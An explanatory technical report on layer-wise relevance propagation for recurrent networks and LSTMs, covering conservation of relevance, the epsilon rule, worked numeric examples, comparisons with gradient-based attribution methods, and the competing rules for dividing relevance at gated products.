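# Relevance Conservation in Layer-wise Relevance Propagation for Sequence Models

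## What does it mean for an explanation to conserve relevance?

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) is a method for explaining a single prediction of a trained neural network. It takes the network's output, such as its score for "rooster" on a given photograph, and divides it among the inputs, so that each pixel, word or measurement gets a share, called its relevance. Relevance is positive if the input counted towards the prediction and negative if it counted against it. *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) introduced the method for image classifiers. Its central idea is conservation, the rule that the total relevance must stay the same as LRP passes the score back through each layer to the inputs. Researchers later extended the method to recurrent networks, which read a sentence or a time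 series one step at a time, so the same rule applies to dividing a prediction among those steps.

### Contribution and sensitivity

This task is called attribution, and people attempting it often confuse two quantities, sensitivity and contribution. *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the difference with a linear model that predicts someone's capital in ten years from two investments, C = 1.05·x1 + 10·x2. If the person puts $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second, the model predicts $115,000. The sensitivities are the derivatives, 1.05 and 10, so an extra dollar in the second investment would return almost ten times as much as an extra dollar in the first. Sensitivities are the right guide to where the next dollar should go. The contributions are the products of weight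 and input, $105,000 and $10,000, which add up to the predicted total and rank the two investments the other way round.

In a linear model with weights w, the contribution of input i is w(i)·x(i), and its sensitivity is w(i) alone. Samek, Arras and colleagues, in *Explaining the Decisions of Convolutional and Recurrent Neural Networks*, require three things of a faithful explanation: its values should add up to the output, they should depend on the data as well as the model, and their signs should separate evidence for the decision from evidence against it. The contributions meet all three requirements, except that their sum leaves out the model's constant term. The weights alone meet none. They are the same for every example, whether or not the feature is present. Many implementations of sensitivity analysis also square the derivative, which removes the sign. Arras, Horn and colleagues point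 out in *What is Relevant in a Text Document?* (2016) that squared derivatives add up to the squared length of the gradient, a measure of how steep the function is, while LRP scores add up to the classification score.

The gap is larger for a nonlinear network because a function's slope at a point has no fixed relation to its value there. A network can be very confident about an input where every derivative is close to zero. Bach and colleagues add that the gradient may point towards a nearby peak where the prediction keeps the same sign, which does little to explain why the score is above zero.

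### Passing the score backwards

In a linear model, multiplying each weight by its input gives that input's contribution to the output, because the output is a sum. A deep network alternates sums with nonlinear functions, and LRP attributes its output one layer at a time.

The procedure first runs the network forwards and records every activation. It then sets the relevance of the chosen output neuron to f(x), the score under explanation, and the relevance of all other output neurons to zero. For a classifier, f(x) is normally the score before the softmax, the final step that turns scores into probabilities. From there each neuron k sends a message R(j←k) back to every neuron j that fed it. Two equations govern the messages:

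- Σⱼ R(j←k) = R(k): the messages leaving neuron k add up to the relevance of k.
- R(j) = Σₖ R(j←k): the relevance of neuron j is the sum of the messages it receives.

The equation for messages leaving a neuron is local conservation. Arras, Arjona-Medina and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs*, compare it to Kirchhoff's law for electric current, under which whatever flows into a junction must flow out again. Conservation between whole layers follows by exchanging the order of two sums:

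Σⱼ R(j) = Σⱼ Σₖ R(j←k) = Σₖ Σⱼ R(j←k) = Σₖ R(k)

Every layer therefore has the same total relevance as the layer above it. Applying this from the output down to the inputs gives global conservation, Σᵢ R(i) = f(x). Global conservation does not imply local conservation, because one neuron could pass on too much relevance and another too little without changing any layer's total.

These equations don't specify how a neuron should divide its relevance, and Bach and colleagues show early in their paper that a bad division can satisfy them. Suppose a linear score is f = 3 − 1 = 2, where one input contributes 3 and another −1. Dividing the 2 in proportion to the contributions' absolute sizes gives relevances of 1.5 and 0.5. These add up to the score, but the input that lowered the score now appears to support it. Under this scheme, every input's relevance has the same sign as the prediction. Bach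 and colleagues therefore define LRP as a set of constraints that many algorithms can satisfy, and warn that conservation doesn't guarantee that an explanation is unique or meaningful.

### The epsilon rule

What fills the gap is a propagation rule, a formula for the individual messages. The most natural choice follows the forward computation. If neuron j has activation a(j) and the connection from j to k has weight w(jk), then j added z(jk) = a(j)·w(jk) to the input of k. Let z(k) be the sum of all such terms plus the bias of k, the constant that the neuron adds regardless of its input. The basic rule hands back relevance in the same proportions:

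R(j←k) = z(jk) / z(k) · R(k)

If an input's term has the opposite sign to the sum, its message has the opposite sign to R(k). This is how negative relevance arises. The nonlinear function applied to the sum does not appear in the formula, so it need not be differentiable. It affects how much relevance neuron k has to distribute, but once R(k) is fixed, the shares depend only on the terms of the sum.

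The trouble comes when large positive and negative terms nearly cancel. Then z(k) is close to zero and the messages can grow without limit. The epsilon rule adds a small stabiliser ε to keep the denominator away from zero:

R(j←k) = z(jk) / (z(k) + ε·sign(z(k))) · R(k)

Here sign(z(k)) is +1 when z(k) is zero or positive and −1 when it is negative, so the stabiliser always moves the denominator away from zero. Its value is typically small, such as the 0.01 that Arras and colleagues used in their text classifier. Both the stabiliser and the bias absorb some relevance, so global conservation holds only approximately in a network that has them. This loss matters more when relevance is propagated back through more time steps.

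Some layers, such as max-pooling layers, have no weighted sum. A max-pooling layer keeps only the largest of several activations and returns all its relevance to the neuron that held the maximum. Rules that treat positive and negative contributions separately are common for image networks, but Samek and colleagues report that the earlier work relied on the epsilon rule for the linear parts of recurrent networks.

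### A network small enough to check by hand

Consider a network with two inputs, two hidden neurons, one output and no biases. The hidden neurons use the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which passes positive values unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Set x1 = 1 and x2 = 2. Then:

- h1 = x1 + x2 = 3
- h2 = 2·x1 − 0.5·x2 = 1
- output = h1 + 2·h2 = 5

h1 contributed 3 to the output and h2 contributed 2, so with ε = 0 those are their relevances. LRP splits h1's relevance between x1 and x2 in the ratio 1 to 2, because x1 contributed 1 to h1 and x2 contributed 2. For h2, x1 contributed 2 and x2 contributed −1, which sum to 1, so LRP assigns 2/1 of h2's relevance to x1 and −1/1 to x2.

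| Messages from | to x1 | to x2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| h1 (relevance 3) | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| h2 (relevance 2) | 4 | −2 | 2 |
| Relevance of the input | 5 | 0 | 5 |

Each hidden neuron's row adds up to that neuron's relevance, which is local conservation. The bottom row adds up to the output, which is global conservation. Conservation fixes the sum of the messages but doesn't limit their size. For example, h2 has a relevance of only 2, but it sends a message of 4, balanced by one of −2.

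x2 has zero relevance even though it was active in both hidden neurons, because its two effects happened to cancel. Setting x2 to zero leaves the output at 5 (h1 falls to 1 and h2 rises to 2). But setting x1 to zero lowers the output by only 3, from 5 to 2, although x1 has a relevance of 5. Without x1, the sum in h2 turns negative and the ReLU sets it to zero. So a relevance of 5 is a share of the score the network gave, and it does not by itself predict what deleting the input would do.

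### Gradient × Input

Gradient × Input, a much simpler method, gives the same answer here. It multiplies each input by the derivative of the output with respect to that input. The derivative is 1 + 2·2 = 5 for x1 and 1 + 2·(−0.5) = 0 for x2. Multiplying these by the inputs, 1 and 2, gives 5 and 0.

Ancona and colleagues explain why by proving that LRP with the epsilon rule, when the stabiliser is small enough to ignore, equals the input multiplied by a modified gradient. Ordinary backpropagation multiplies by the slope g′(z) of the nonlinear function g at each neuron, while LRP in effect multiplies by the ratio g(z)/z. For a ReLU, both are 1 when z is positive and 0 when it is negative. *Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations* (Arras, Osman and colleagues, 2019) gives the full conditions for LRP to equal the input times the ordinary gradient, which are that the epsilon rule is used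 throughout with ε = 0 and that the network has no nonlinearities other than ReLU and max-pooling.

Outside those conditions, the two can differ greatly. The hyperbolic tangent (tanh), which maps any number into the range from −1 to 1, has a slope of about 0.07 at z = 2, while tanh(2)/2 is about 0.48, so LRP passes back almost seven times as much as the gradient does. The sigmoid, which maps numbers into the range from 0 to 1, causes a different problem because its value at zero is 0.5. At z = 0.01, the ratio of its output to its input is about 50, while its slope is only 0.25. Ancona and colleagues found that epsilon-rule LRP failed to give meaningful attributions in networks with sigmoid activations. Recurrent networks commonly contain both functions and also multiply neurons together, a case the modified-gradient proof doesn't cover.

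Sources disagree about whether biases break the match between LRP and Gradient × Input. Sarpong and Commey (2026) state that they do in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey that classifies attribution methods by their mathematical assumptions, and cite Ancona and colleagues. But the proof by Ancona and colleagues keeps the bias in the denominator, so it holds even when biases are present. For example, a neuron that computes ReLU(x + 1) outputs 3 when x = 2. LRP gives the input 2/3 of that output, which is 2, and Gradient × Input also gives 1·2 = 2. The methods agree, but relevance is not conserved, because the remaining unit belongs to the bias. The survey's statement does hold for a variant, allowed by Bach and colleagues, that redistributes the bias's share among the inputs. The input would then receive all 3 units under LRP, but still 2 under Gradient × Input.

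### Other methods whose scores add up

Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT also require their scores to add up to a fixed total. Integrated Gradients uses a baseline, a reference input x′ that stands for the absence of information (often all zeros). It averages the gradient along a straight line from the baseline to the actual input x, then multiplies each input's average gradient by the change in that input. The scores add up to f(x) − f(x′), a property called completeness. DeepLIFT also uses a reference input, but it works backwards through the layers as LRP does, dividing up the difference between each neuron's activation and its reference activation. The corresponding property is called summation-to-delta, where delta is the same difference, f(x) − f(x′).

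In general, the methods preserve different totals. In the small network above, the baseline (0, 2) gives a reference output of 2, so both reference-based methods have only 3 units to distribute. The totals are the same when the baseline output is zero, as it is for an all-zero baseline in a ReLU network without biases. In that case, Sarpong and Commey are right to conclude from comparing the three properties that the methods differ in how they distribute the total and not in what they preserve.

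| Method | Score of x1 | Score of x2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared gradient | 25 | 0 | 25 |
| Gradient × Input | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| LRP, epsilon rule with ε = 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Integrated Gradients, baseline (0, 0) | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Integrated Gradients, baseline (0, 2) | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| DeepLIFT, baseline (0, 2) | 3 | 0 | 3 |

A score of 3 for x1 correctly accounts for the step from (0, 2) to (1, 2), and a score of 5 is correct when dividing the whole output. Anyone comparing two explanations has to know which total each one divides. Another difference is that completeness constrains only the inputs and the output, whereas LRP requires a balance at every neuron in between, and so assigns relevance to hidden neurons as well as to inputs. This is useful for sequence models because their hidden neurons carry information from one time step to the next.

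Multiplication can break conservation. Ancona and colleagues show that DeepLIFT in its usual form violates summation-to-delta on a function as simple as ReLU(x1 − 1)·ReLU(x2), while Integrated Gradients still satisfies completeness. The networks in the rest of this report contain many such products.

### Recurrent networks and the LSTM

A recurrent network reads a sequence x₁, x₂, …, x_T one element at a time. At each time step it combines the current element with its own output from the step before, always using the same weights. Its diagram therefore contains a loop, but a backward pass needs a place to begin and end. The standard solution is to unroll the network by drawing a separate copy for each time step, with arrows from each copy to the next. For a sequence of 50 words, this gives a feed-forward network of 50 copies that share their weights, with one word entering at each copy.

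LRP can be applied to the unrolled network because, as Arras and colleagues point out, the conservation principle holds for any directed graph without cycles, and unrolling removes the loops. A neuron's relevance is the sum of the messages from everything it feeds, whether in its own time step or the next. Each element of the sequence is usually a vector, such as the list of numbers that represents a word, and the relevance of a time step is the sum of the relevance of the vector's components.

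Most work on LRP for sequences concerns the long short-term memory network (LSTM). In a plain recurrent network the training signal tends to shrink or explode as it passes back through many steps, and the most recent inputs end up with most of the credit. The LSTM adds a memory cell that accumulates information over time, together with gates that control what enters, stays and leaves. Six equations describe one time step in the form Arras and colleagues use, written here with the usual choice of tanh:

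| Quantity | Equation | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Cell input | zₜ = tanh(W_z xₜ + U_z yₜ₋₁ + b_z) | New content for the memory |
| Input gate | iₜ = σ(W_i xₜ + U_i yₜ₋₁ + b_i) | Fraction of the new content that enters |
| Forget gate | fₜ = σ(W_f xₜ + U_f yₜ₋₁ + b_f) | Fraction of the old memory that stays |
| Cell state | cₜ = iₜ ⊙ zₜ + fₜ ⊙ cₜ₋₁ | The memory after the update |
| Output gate | oₜ = σ(W_o xₜ + U_o yₜ₋₁ + b_o) | Fraction of the memory's content that leaves |
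| Cell output | yₜ = oₜ ⊙ tanh(cₜ) | What the next step and later layers receive |

The W matrices hold the weights on the current input, the U matrices hold the weights on the previous output, and the b vectors are biases. The symbol σ stands for the sigmoid, which keeps every gate between 0 (closed) and 1 (open), and ⊙ multiplies two vectors component by component. A forget gate near 1 preserves the memory, despite the gate's name. Many papers write hₜ for the output yₜ and call it the hidden state.

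If one component of an LSTM's memory is 2, the forget gate is 0.9, the cell input is 0.8 and the input gate is 0.5, the component's new value is 0.5·0.8 + 0.9·2 = 2.2. If the forget gate were 1 and the input gate 0, the value would pass to the next step unchanged, and it could do so for hundreds of steps. This lets an LSTM base a prediction on input from much earlier in the sequence.

To apply LRP, Arras and colleagues break the cell down into weighted sums, an accumulation that updates the memory, and gated products. The epsilon rule covers the weighted sums inside the brackets and the accumulation, which adds two terms. Relevance passes unchanged through tanh and σ. But when a gate of 0.5 multiplies a cell input of 0.8, the result is not a sum of parts, so the epsilon rule has no proportions by which to divide the relevance, and conservation alone allows any split between the two factors.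 Each time step contains three such products, and every path from an earlier input to a later output crosses at least two of them.

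## How is a prediction divided among earlier time steps?

LRP works through an unrolled network in the reverse of the order in which the network computed its activations. A neuron can divide its relevance only after it has received a message from every neuron it feeds. The network has to be unrolled first because a neuron inside a loop would need a message that depends on its own relevance. In an unrolled LSTM, LRP starts at the output and moves from the last time step back to the first. The memory at step t, for instance, needs two messages before its relevance can be divided, one from the cell output yₜ and one from the memory at step t+1.

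### The time cut

An image classifier receives all its pixels at the bottom layer, so the relevance in every layer above sums to the whole score. A recurrent network receives one input element at each time step, so the backward pass assigns the last word its relevance first and passes the rest back towards the first word. A comparison of the totals at two time steps must therefore include the relevance already assigned to later words.

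Xiong, Schnake and colleagues (2026) solve this in *Normalized Relevance Measure as a Unifying Framework* by redrawing the network. They move every input to the first layer and copy it unchanged from layer to layer until it reaches the step that reads it. Each layer then holds the hidden state and all the inputs that have not yet been read. A copy has only one source, so all its relevance goes back to the original input. Nothing enters or leaves at the intermediate layers, so the total relevance is again the same in every layer.

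The same bookkeeping works on the ordinary unrolled network. A time cut is a line across the network between two steps, t and t+1. Under conservation, for every such line:

output score = relevance crossing the cut + R(xₜ₊₁) + R(xₜ₊₂) + … + R(x_T)

Moving the cut back one step transfers the share of xₜ from the first term to the others without changing the sum. When the cut lies before the first word, no relevance crosses it because the memory starts at zero, so the equation becomes global conservation. If the network has biases or the rule has a stabiliser, the right-hand side must also include the relevance they absorbed at time steps after the cut.

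Xiong and colleagues tested what happens to an explanation without this balance. They built sequences of 100 steps in which only step 80 differed between the two classes, so a good explanation should single out that step. They then trained a linear recurrent network that classified the sequences with 100% accuracy. Under the propagation rule they chose, the shares add up to 1.5 instead of 1. When they rescaled the shares to add up to 1, step 80 received the highest relevance. Without the rescaling, relevance exploded in the early steps (a factor of 1.5 compounded over 20 steps is more than 3,000). The unscaled rule is a weak baseline, since the epsilon rule that most work on recurrent networks uses already conserves relevance approximately. Still, the experiment shows that scores from different time steps are comparable only if the total stays fixed from one cut to the next.

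### Passing relevance through the memory

Each of the three elementary computations in an LSTM cell has its own backward step:

| Computation | Forward | Backward |
|---|---|---|
| Linear map | Weighted sum of inputs, plus a bias | Epsilon rule, in proportion to each term |
| Gated product | Gate × signal | All relevance to the signal |
| Accumulation | cₜ = pₜ + fₜ·cₜ₋₁ | Epsilon rule, applied to the two terms |

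Here pₜ = iₜ·zₜ is the stored value, the new content that the input gate lets into the memory at step t. The product rule in the table is the signal-take-all rule, one of several candidates. *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs*, by Arras and colleagues, uses it to work out how relevance spreads over time. *Evaluating neural network explanation methods using hybrid documents and morphological agreement* (2018) describes this choice as treating the gates as weights that change with the time step rather than as neurons.

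Suppose that the final memory c_T has relevance R(c_T), and let k = R(c_T)/c_T be its relevance per unit of memory. With no stabiliser, the derivation takes three steps:

1. The final memory is the sum of p_T and f_T·c_T₋₁. The epsilon rule gives each term its value times k, so R(p_T) = p_T·k and R(c_T₋₁) = f_T·c_T₋₁·k.
2. The memory at step T−1 therefore has relevance f_T·k per unit. It is itself a sum of two terms, and the same rule gives R(p_T₋₁) = p_T₋₁·f_T·k.
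3. Every further step back multiplies the relevance per unit by one more forget gate.

The general result is:

R(pₜ) = pₜ · (fₜ₊₁ · fₜ₊₂ · … · f_T) · k

The relevance of an earlier step is its stored value, times the product of all later forget gates, times a factor k common to all steps. The stored value can be positive or negative, so two steps can have relevance of opposite sign. The product of forget gates is the fraction of the stored value that remains in memory at the final step. The factor k depends on how the rest of the network used the final memory.

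Murdoch and Szlam (2017), in *Automatic Rule Extraction from Long Short Term Memory Networks*, found the same products by working forwards. Expanding the memory equation step by step gives c_T as the sum of the terms pₜ·(fₜ₊₁ · … · f_T). LRP multiplies each term by k, so in this simplified cell it assigns relevance to each time step in exact proportion to what that step contributed to the final memory.

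Murdoch and Szlam also tested whether the forget gates matter in practice. They scored words with and without the later forget gates, then built a simple classifier that searches text for the high-scoring phrases. On Yelp reviews, which averaged 160 words, the classifier reached 86.5% accuracy with the forget gates and 81.2% without. On single sentences from film reviews, the results were similar, at 76.2% with the gates and 77.4% without. This fits the formula, because a longer text has more steps at which the forget gates can discard information. Their scores treat the output gate and tanh differently from LRP, so the result supports the forget-gate factor more than LRP as a whole.

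### One memory cell over three steps

Take a single memory cell that stores 0.8, −0.2 and 0.6 at three successive steps. Its forget gate is always 0.5, and the output is simply twice the final memory. The memory starts at zero and develops as follows:

- c₁ = 0.8
- c₂ = −0.2 + 0.5·0.8 = 0.2
- c₃ = 0.6 + 0.5·0.2 = 0.7
- output = 2·0.7 = 1.4

The common factor k is the output weight, 2. The third stored value has passed through no later forget gate, so its relevance is 0.6·2 = 1.2. The second has passed through one, so its relevance is −0.2·0.5·2 = −0.2. The first has passed through two, so its relevance is 0.8·0.25·2 = 0.4. The three relevances add up to 1.4.

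Relevance is also conserved across a cut between steps 2 and 3. Step 3 receives 1.2. The old memory, carried over from step 2, contributed 0.5·0.2 = 0.1 to the final memory and so receives 0.2, which brings the total to 1.4. At step 2, LRP divides that 0.2 into 0.4 for the first step and −0.2 for the second.

If the forget gate is 1 instead, the cell keeps everything, and the final memory is 0.8 − 0.2 + 0.6 = 1.2:

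| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored value | 0.8 | −0.2 | 0.6 | |
| Relevance, forget gate 0.5 | 0.4 | −0.2 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Relevance, forget gate 1 | 1.6 | −0.4 | 1.2 | 2.4 |

### Fading relevance and forgetting

With the smaller forget gate, the first step's share of the output drops from two thirds to under a third because less of its stored value reaches the output. Relevance is still conserved, since each row adds up to its own output. We can check the first step's relevance by replacing the 0.8 with zero, which lowers the output from 1.4 to 1.0 when the forget gate is 0.5, and from 2.4 to 0.8 when it is 1. Both drops equal the relevance of step 1. The match is exact because the gates in this example are constants, whereas in a trained LSTM, changing one word also changes the gates.

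Arras and colleagues point out that the product of forget gates tends to shrink exponentially, so only the few most recent steps receive much relevance. They call this a problem, and it is one for anyone who wants the network to remember early events. One of their remedies is to build cells whose forget gate is always 1. This rightly changes the network rather than the propagation rule. In the example, a rule that gave the first step more than 0.4 would credit it with an effect it did not have.

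How fast the fade happens depends strongly on the gate's exact value. Mahto, Turek and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-timescale Representation Learning in LSTM Language Models*, define the timescale of a memory cell as −1/log f, the number of steps in which its content shrinks by a factor of e, about 2.7. They derive this for a cell that receives no new input and no influence from earlier outputs. The formula gives:

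| Forget gate | Timescale in steps | Left after 10 steps | Left after 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.4 | 0.1% | practically nothing |
| 0.9 | 9.5 | 35% | 0.5% |
| 0.99 | 99.5 | 90% | 61% |

Mahto and colleagues also found that these timescales depend on the training data. They trained one language model on ordinary English and another on artificial text in which each word depended only on the word before it, then estimated every cell's timescale from its average forget gate. The first model had a wide spread of timescales with a long tail of slow cells, while the second model's timescales clustered around a single short value. So a network largely learns the fade from its data, according to how far back the data are informative. A real LSTM also has hundreds of cells, and an early word's relevance is the sum of what fast and slow cells retained of it, so the total need not follow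 a single exponential curve.

### A second route into the past

Arras and colleagues state that they simplify the derivation by assuming that the signal zₜ depends only on the current input. In a standard LSTM, zₜ also depends on the previous output yₜ₋₁, so the value stored at step t partly depends on earlier words.

Hao (2020), in *Attribution Analysis of Grammatical Dependencies in LSTMs*, works out the backward pass without the simplification. The relevance of a stored value now splits three ways, between the current input, the previous output and the bias. The previous output is a gated copy of the previous memory, so its share goes there too. The memory at step t−1 therefore receives relevance by two routes:

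R(cₜ₋₁) = R(cₜ) · fₜ·cₜ₋₁/cₜ + R(yₜ₋₁)

The first term is the message through the forget gate, as before. The second comes through the signal.

To see the effect, return to the cell with forget gate 0.5. Suppose that three quarters of the weighted sum behind the third signal came from the third word and one quarter from y₂, with no bias. The stored value of 0.6 still has relevance 1.2, but only 0.9 of this stays with the third word. The other 0.3 goes back to the memory at step 2 and joins the 0.2 that arrived through the forget gate. That memory now has 0.5 to divide. It consists of 0.4 from step 1 and −0.2 from step 2, so LRP divides the 0.5 in the ratio 2 to −1. If the first two signals depend only on their own words, the result is:

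| | Word 1 | Word 2 | Word 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signal reads only the current word | 0.4 | −0.2 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| A quarter of signal 3 comes from y₂ | 1.0 | −0.5 | 0.9 | 1.4 |

The total is the same, and so is the balance at the cut between steps 2 and 3, where 0.5 crosses and 0.9 has already gone to the third word. But the first word now receives more relevance than the third. Even if the forget gate at step 3 were fully closed, relevance could still reach earlier steps through y₂. The product of forget gates therefore describes how relevance fades inside the memory, but it does not set an upper limit on how much an early word can receive. The biases can also retain some relevance at every step, because each time step in an unrolled network has its own copy of them.

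If the backward pass stops too soon, the relevance at a time cut is left unassigned. *Explaining Temporal Graph Neural Networks via Feature-induced Information Flow* (Xiong, Schnake and colleagues, 2026) identifies this fault in explanations of networks that read a series of events, such as contacts between people during an epidemic. These networks usually keep a recurrent memory for each person and update it after every contact. Earlier explanation methods mostly covered the later stages, which turn the memories into a prediction, so they could miss the events that had shaped the memories. Xiong and colleagues continue the backward pass through the memory updates, so they can trace a whole chain of infection. Their method outperformed the existing methods they compared it with on two synthetic datasets and a real dataset of political events.

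### One score per word, from two directions

Arras, Montavon and colleagues (2017) got one score per word in *Explaining Recurrent Neural Network Predictions in Sentiment Analysis* by adding up the relevances of the 60 numbers that represented the word. Relevances can also be added across several words. Hao adds up the relevances of "in", "front" and "of" to get one score for the compound preposition, which makes sentences with prepositions of different lengths comparable. In both cases, positive and negative relevances can cancel, so a score near zero may be the sum of two large opposing effects.

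The network in the 2017 study was bidirectional, with one LSTM reading the sentence from left to right and a separate LSTM reading it from right to left. A linear layer computed a score for each class from the final outputs of both. Each score is the sum of the two LSTMs' contributions and a bias, so the epsilon rule is enough to divide it between the two directions. If one direction contributed 3 to a score of 2 and the other contributed −1, the first distributes 3 units of relevance among the words and the second distributes −1. Each word's relevance is the sum of what it receives from both directions. Each direction also has its own time cuts, and the last word one LSTM reads is the first word the other reads.

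### Relevance by position in the sentence

Arras and colleagues used these word scores to measure which parts of a sentence receive the most relevance. Their network sorted sentences from film reviews into five classes, from very negative to very positive. They took the 1,104 test sentences with at least 19 words, half of the test set, and divided each into ten equal intervals. They added up the absolute relevance of the words in each interval and scaled the results to sum to one. Because they used absolute values, the distribution shows how much evidence each interval contains, whether for or against a class, and no longer divides the score itself.

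Most of the relevance fell in the second half of the sentence for every target class except neutral. For the neutral class, relevance was concentrated in the last steps each LSTM computed. These steps lie at opposite ends of the sentence, so the distribution was almost symmetric.

Forgetting alone would produce a pattern like the neutral one, since the left-to-right LSTM has read the end of the sentence most recently and the right-to-left LSTM the beginning. It does not explain why the other classes have more relevance in the second half. Arras and colleagues tentatively suggest that longer sentences in reviews tend to introduce the film first and give the verdict at the end. This is plausible, but they did not test it. They also noticed that relevance was spread more smoothly in the left-to-right LSTM than in the other, which surprised them because the design treats both directions the same.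 Part of the imbalance between the two halves could therefore come from differences in what the two LSTMs happened to learn.

Low relevance in the middle of a text also calls for caution, because it can mean either that the writer put little of importance there or that the network made little use of those words. In a later study, *Why and when should you pool?* (2020), Maini, Kolluru and colleagues examined bidirectional LSTMs that, like this one, pass only their final outputs to the classifier. At test time, they added random Wikipedia sentences to film reviews, leaving the review at the beginning, middle or end. Accuracy fell more when the added text surrounded the review than when it was on one side only. The networks responded less to words in the middle, regardless of what those words were. The texts were more than 100 words long, so the effect may be weaker in single sentences.

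## How much relevance should a gate receive?

LRP can divide a sum into its terms, but a product has no terms to divide. When a gate of 0.5 multiplies a signal of 0.8, the product is 0.4, and setting either factor to zero removes all of it. If each factor's relevance is the amount lost when it is set to zero, the gate and the signal each receive 0.4, for a total of 0.8, twice the product.

Conservation fixes only the sum of the gate's and signal's relevance. If their product has a relevance of 1, LRP could give each a half, or it could give the gate 100 and the signal −99. The choice affects the final explanation because the gate and signal have separate weights and may respond to different words.

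### Gradient × Input counts a product twice

For a product p = g·s, Gradient × Input gives these scores:

- Gate: the derivative of p with respect to g is s, so the score is g·s = p.
- Signal: the derivative of p with respect to s is g, so the score is s·g = p.

The scores add up to 2p. By the same calculation, the scores for a product p of n factors add up to n·p. In an LSTM, a signal stored ten steps before the output passes through an input gate, ten forget gates and an output gate. If we ignore the tanh on the memory, its contribution is the product of 13 factors, the signal and the 12 gates, and their scores add up to 13 times that contribution.

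The same doubling explains why DeepLIFT violates summation-to-delta on ReLU(x1 − 1)·ReLU(x2), the function that Ancona and colleagues used as a counterexample. At x1 = 3 and x2 = 2, the output is 4, but DeepLIFT with a baseline of zero gives each input a score of 4.

In an LSTM, a gate's score passes back through a sigmoid before reaching the words. Gradient × Input multiplies the score there by a·(1 − g), where g is the gate's value and a is its weighted sum. For a gate of 0.9, a is about 2.2, so only 22% of the score gets past the sigmoid. For a gate of 0.1, a is about −2.2, so the score roughly doubles and changes sign. LRP passes relevance through the sigmoid unchanged, so if it used ordinary gradients at products, the whole excess would continue backwards.

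### The dispute over LRP on LSTMs

This problem led to a dispute about an early comparison of attribution methods. Ancona and colleagues included an LSTM that classified IMDB film reviews with 87.3% accuracy. They deleted random groups of words and measured how well each group's summed relevance predicted the change in the output. In *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs*, Arras and colleagues object that this comparison used standard gradients to pass relevance through products, which violates local conservation. They therefore consider the LRP results inconclusive. They repeat the objection in *Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations*.

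The method Ancona and colleagues published supports this objection. They limit their modified-gradient formula to layers "without multiplicative units", and their sample code replaces only the gradient of the activation functions. A product in an LSTM would therefore keep its ordinary gradient, so the gate and the signal would each receive the product's full relevance. They tested a hybrid that uses LRP at the activation functions and Gradient × Input at the products, and the result is weak evidence of how a conserving version would have performed. The objection doesn't affect their results for feed-forward networks, which have no gates.

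The two groups disagree less than this suggests. Ancona and colleagues acknowledge that LRP can work on LSTMs with an adjusted product rule, and cite the 2017 paper by Arras and colleagues as an example. But they note that the adjustment doesn't fit their formula and needs a custom implementation. The product rule also seems to have been the main problem with using DeepLIFT on recurrent networks, since Arras and colleagues report that DeepLIFT performs about as well as LRP with the same product rule.

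### Four rules that conserve relevance

Researchers have used four product rules that preserve total relevance. The last two columns of the table apply each rule to a gate of 0.9 and a signal of −0.5, whose product has a relevance of 1.

| Rule | Share of the gate | Share of the signal | Gate 0.9 | Signal −0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signal-take-all | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Proportional | g / (g + s) | s / (g + s) | 2.25 | −1.25 |
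| Absolute-value | \|g\| / (\|g\| + \|s\|) | \|s\| / (\|g\| + \|s\|) | 0.64 | 0.36 |
| Equal-split | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Arras and colleagues proposed the signal-take-all rule in their 2017 study of sentiment analysis. Ding, Liu and colleagues used the proportional rule the same year to explain a Chinese–English translation system in *Visualizing and Understanding Neural Machine Translation*. They defined how to compute shares for each type of operation. For a product, they took the formula for a sum and replaced the weighted inputs with the two factors, without explaining why a product should follow that formula. They judged the results by looking at individual translations, for example to see why the system had repeated the word "history".

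Arras and colleagues also attribute the proportional rule to *RUDDER* (Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues, 2018), a method for learning from delayed rewards. They attribute the equal-split rule to *RUDDER* alone. They included the absolute-value rule as a variant in their own comparisons.

The proportional rule has an unstable denominator, because a negative signal can almost cancel the gate in the sum g + s:

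| Gate | Signal | Product | Gate's share | Signal's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | −0.89 | −0.801 | 90 | −89 |
| 0.9 | −0.91 | −0.819 | −90 | 91 |

The product hardly changes between the two rows, but both shares become very large and switch signs. The epsilon rule for ordinary sums has a similar denominator, but when that sum is close to zero, the output of a tanh or ReLU neuron is too, and the neuron's relevance usually shrinks with it. A product's relevance need not shrink when g + s is close to zero, because the product itself can be far from zero. Here g + s is almost zero while the product is about −0.8.

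A stabiliser limits the size of the shares but violates conservation. In their sentiment experiment, Arras and colleagues needed a stabiliser of 0.2 to make the proportional rule numerically stable, compared with 0.001 for the other rules. For the gate of 0.9 and signal of −0.5, a stabiliser of 0.2 changes the shares to 1.5 and −0.83, which add up to 0.67, so a third of the relevance is lost. For the signal of −0.89, 95% is lost.

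The absolute-value rule is stable, but it shares another weakness with the proportional rule. Both give a gate more relevance the less it changes the signal, because they compare the sizes of two numbers that have different roles. If a gate of 0.9 multiplies a signal of 0.1, both rules give the gate 90% of the relevance, although it let the signal through almost unchanged. If the gate were 0.1 and the signal 0.9, the product would be the same, but the gate would receive only 10%.

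### The case for giving everything to the signal

Arras and colleagues justified the signal-take-all rule by pointing out that the gate already determines how much of the signal is kept in the forward pass, and so how much relevance the product later receives. Suppose two signals of 0.8 pass through gates of 0.9 and 0.1, and the next neuron adds the products, 0.72 and 0.08. If that neuron has a relevance of 0.8, the epsilon rule gives 0.72 to the first product and 0.08 to the second. Each signal then receives all the relevance of its product. The signal behind the nearly closed gate gets one ninth as much as the other, even though the signal-take-all rule never uses the gate's value.

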